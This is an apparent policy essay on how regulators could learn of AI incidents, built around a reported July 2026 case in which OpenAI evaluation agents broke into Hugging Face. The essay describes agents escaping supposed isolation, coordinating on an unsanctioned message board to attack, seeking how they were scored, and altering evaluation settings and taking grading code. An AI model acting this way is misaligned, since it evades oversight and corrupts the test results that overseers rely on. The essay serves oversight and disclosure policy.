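A state that wants to check what the laboratories tell it competes with them for the few people who have the necessary expertise, as the careers of the people involved show. Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports.

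### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The case shows what an outside reviewer can establish about such an event and whether any filing would have warned officials beforehand.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

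METR could count the agents and trace their cooperation because it examined their actions and reasoning. Its conclusion about motive is more tentative because a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted. Someone with only the public model and a registration form could not have seen any of this.

The inquiry was also expensive. Stan reports that it used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for, so METR presumably had AI models do much of the reading. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would buy 80 billion tokens, or about 67 million for each of the 1,200 agents. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need four million hours to get through 80 billion. Even if the models read the same records several times, no team of human auditors could have done the reading alone, and few public authorities have budgeted for such an inquiry.

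OpenAI's payment is a weakness in the arrangement, although METR still published findings that embarrassed the company. If an authority can't pay for the tokens needed to read a developer's records, it depends on the developer for both the records and the tokens.

According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared. The EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, a case that tests whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*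 that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover a model they keep in-house.

Suppose, though, that OpenAI had filed a complete and honest entry in June. Most of the usual fields would have been little help:

| Field | What the entry could have shown | Warning of the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | OpenAI and an internal name | No |
| Training compute | One large number | No |
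| Capabilities | Strong hacking skills when the model has tools | In part: an escape would be serious |
| Test results | Scores on hacking tasks | In part, for the same reason |
| Place of supply | None | No |
| Internal use | Many agents running attacks with reduced safeguards | Yes, as a reason to ask about isolation |
| Unexpected behaviour in training | Abnormal communication between agents | Yes |

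The last row is the most important. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communication during tests in May and let training continue. In its 26 August report, OpenAI acknowledged unauthorised communication among the misbehaviour it had seen. If a form had included a question about what unexpected behaviour the company had observed that quarter and what it had done about it, an accurate answer would have given officials several weeks to ask more. Neither the Parliament's 2023 list nor New York's disclosure statement contains such a question.

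The more obvious question of whether OpenAI's test agents were isolated from the internet and from each other might have failed, because OpenAI could have answered yes and believed it. Penalties for lying do not correct honest mistakes, so the form would have to include a question about how the company knew. A good answer would be that an outside team had spent a week inside the test environment trying to get a message out. A regulator could then send its own team to repeat the test.

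Test scores in a filing can also be false without the developer knowing it. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Scores copied from those computers into a filing could have been false, so developers should also report whether the model could have reached the software that graded it.
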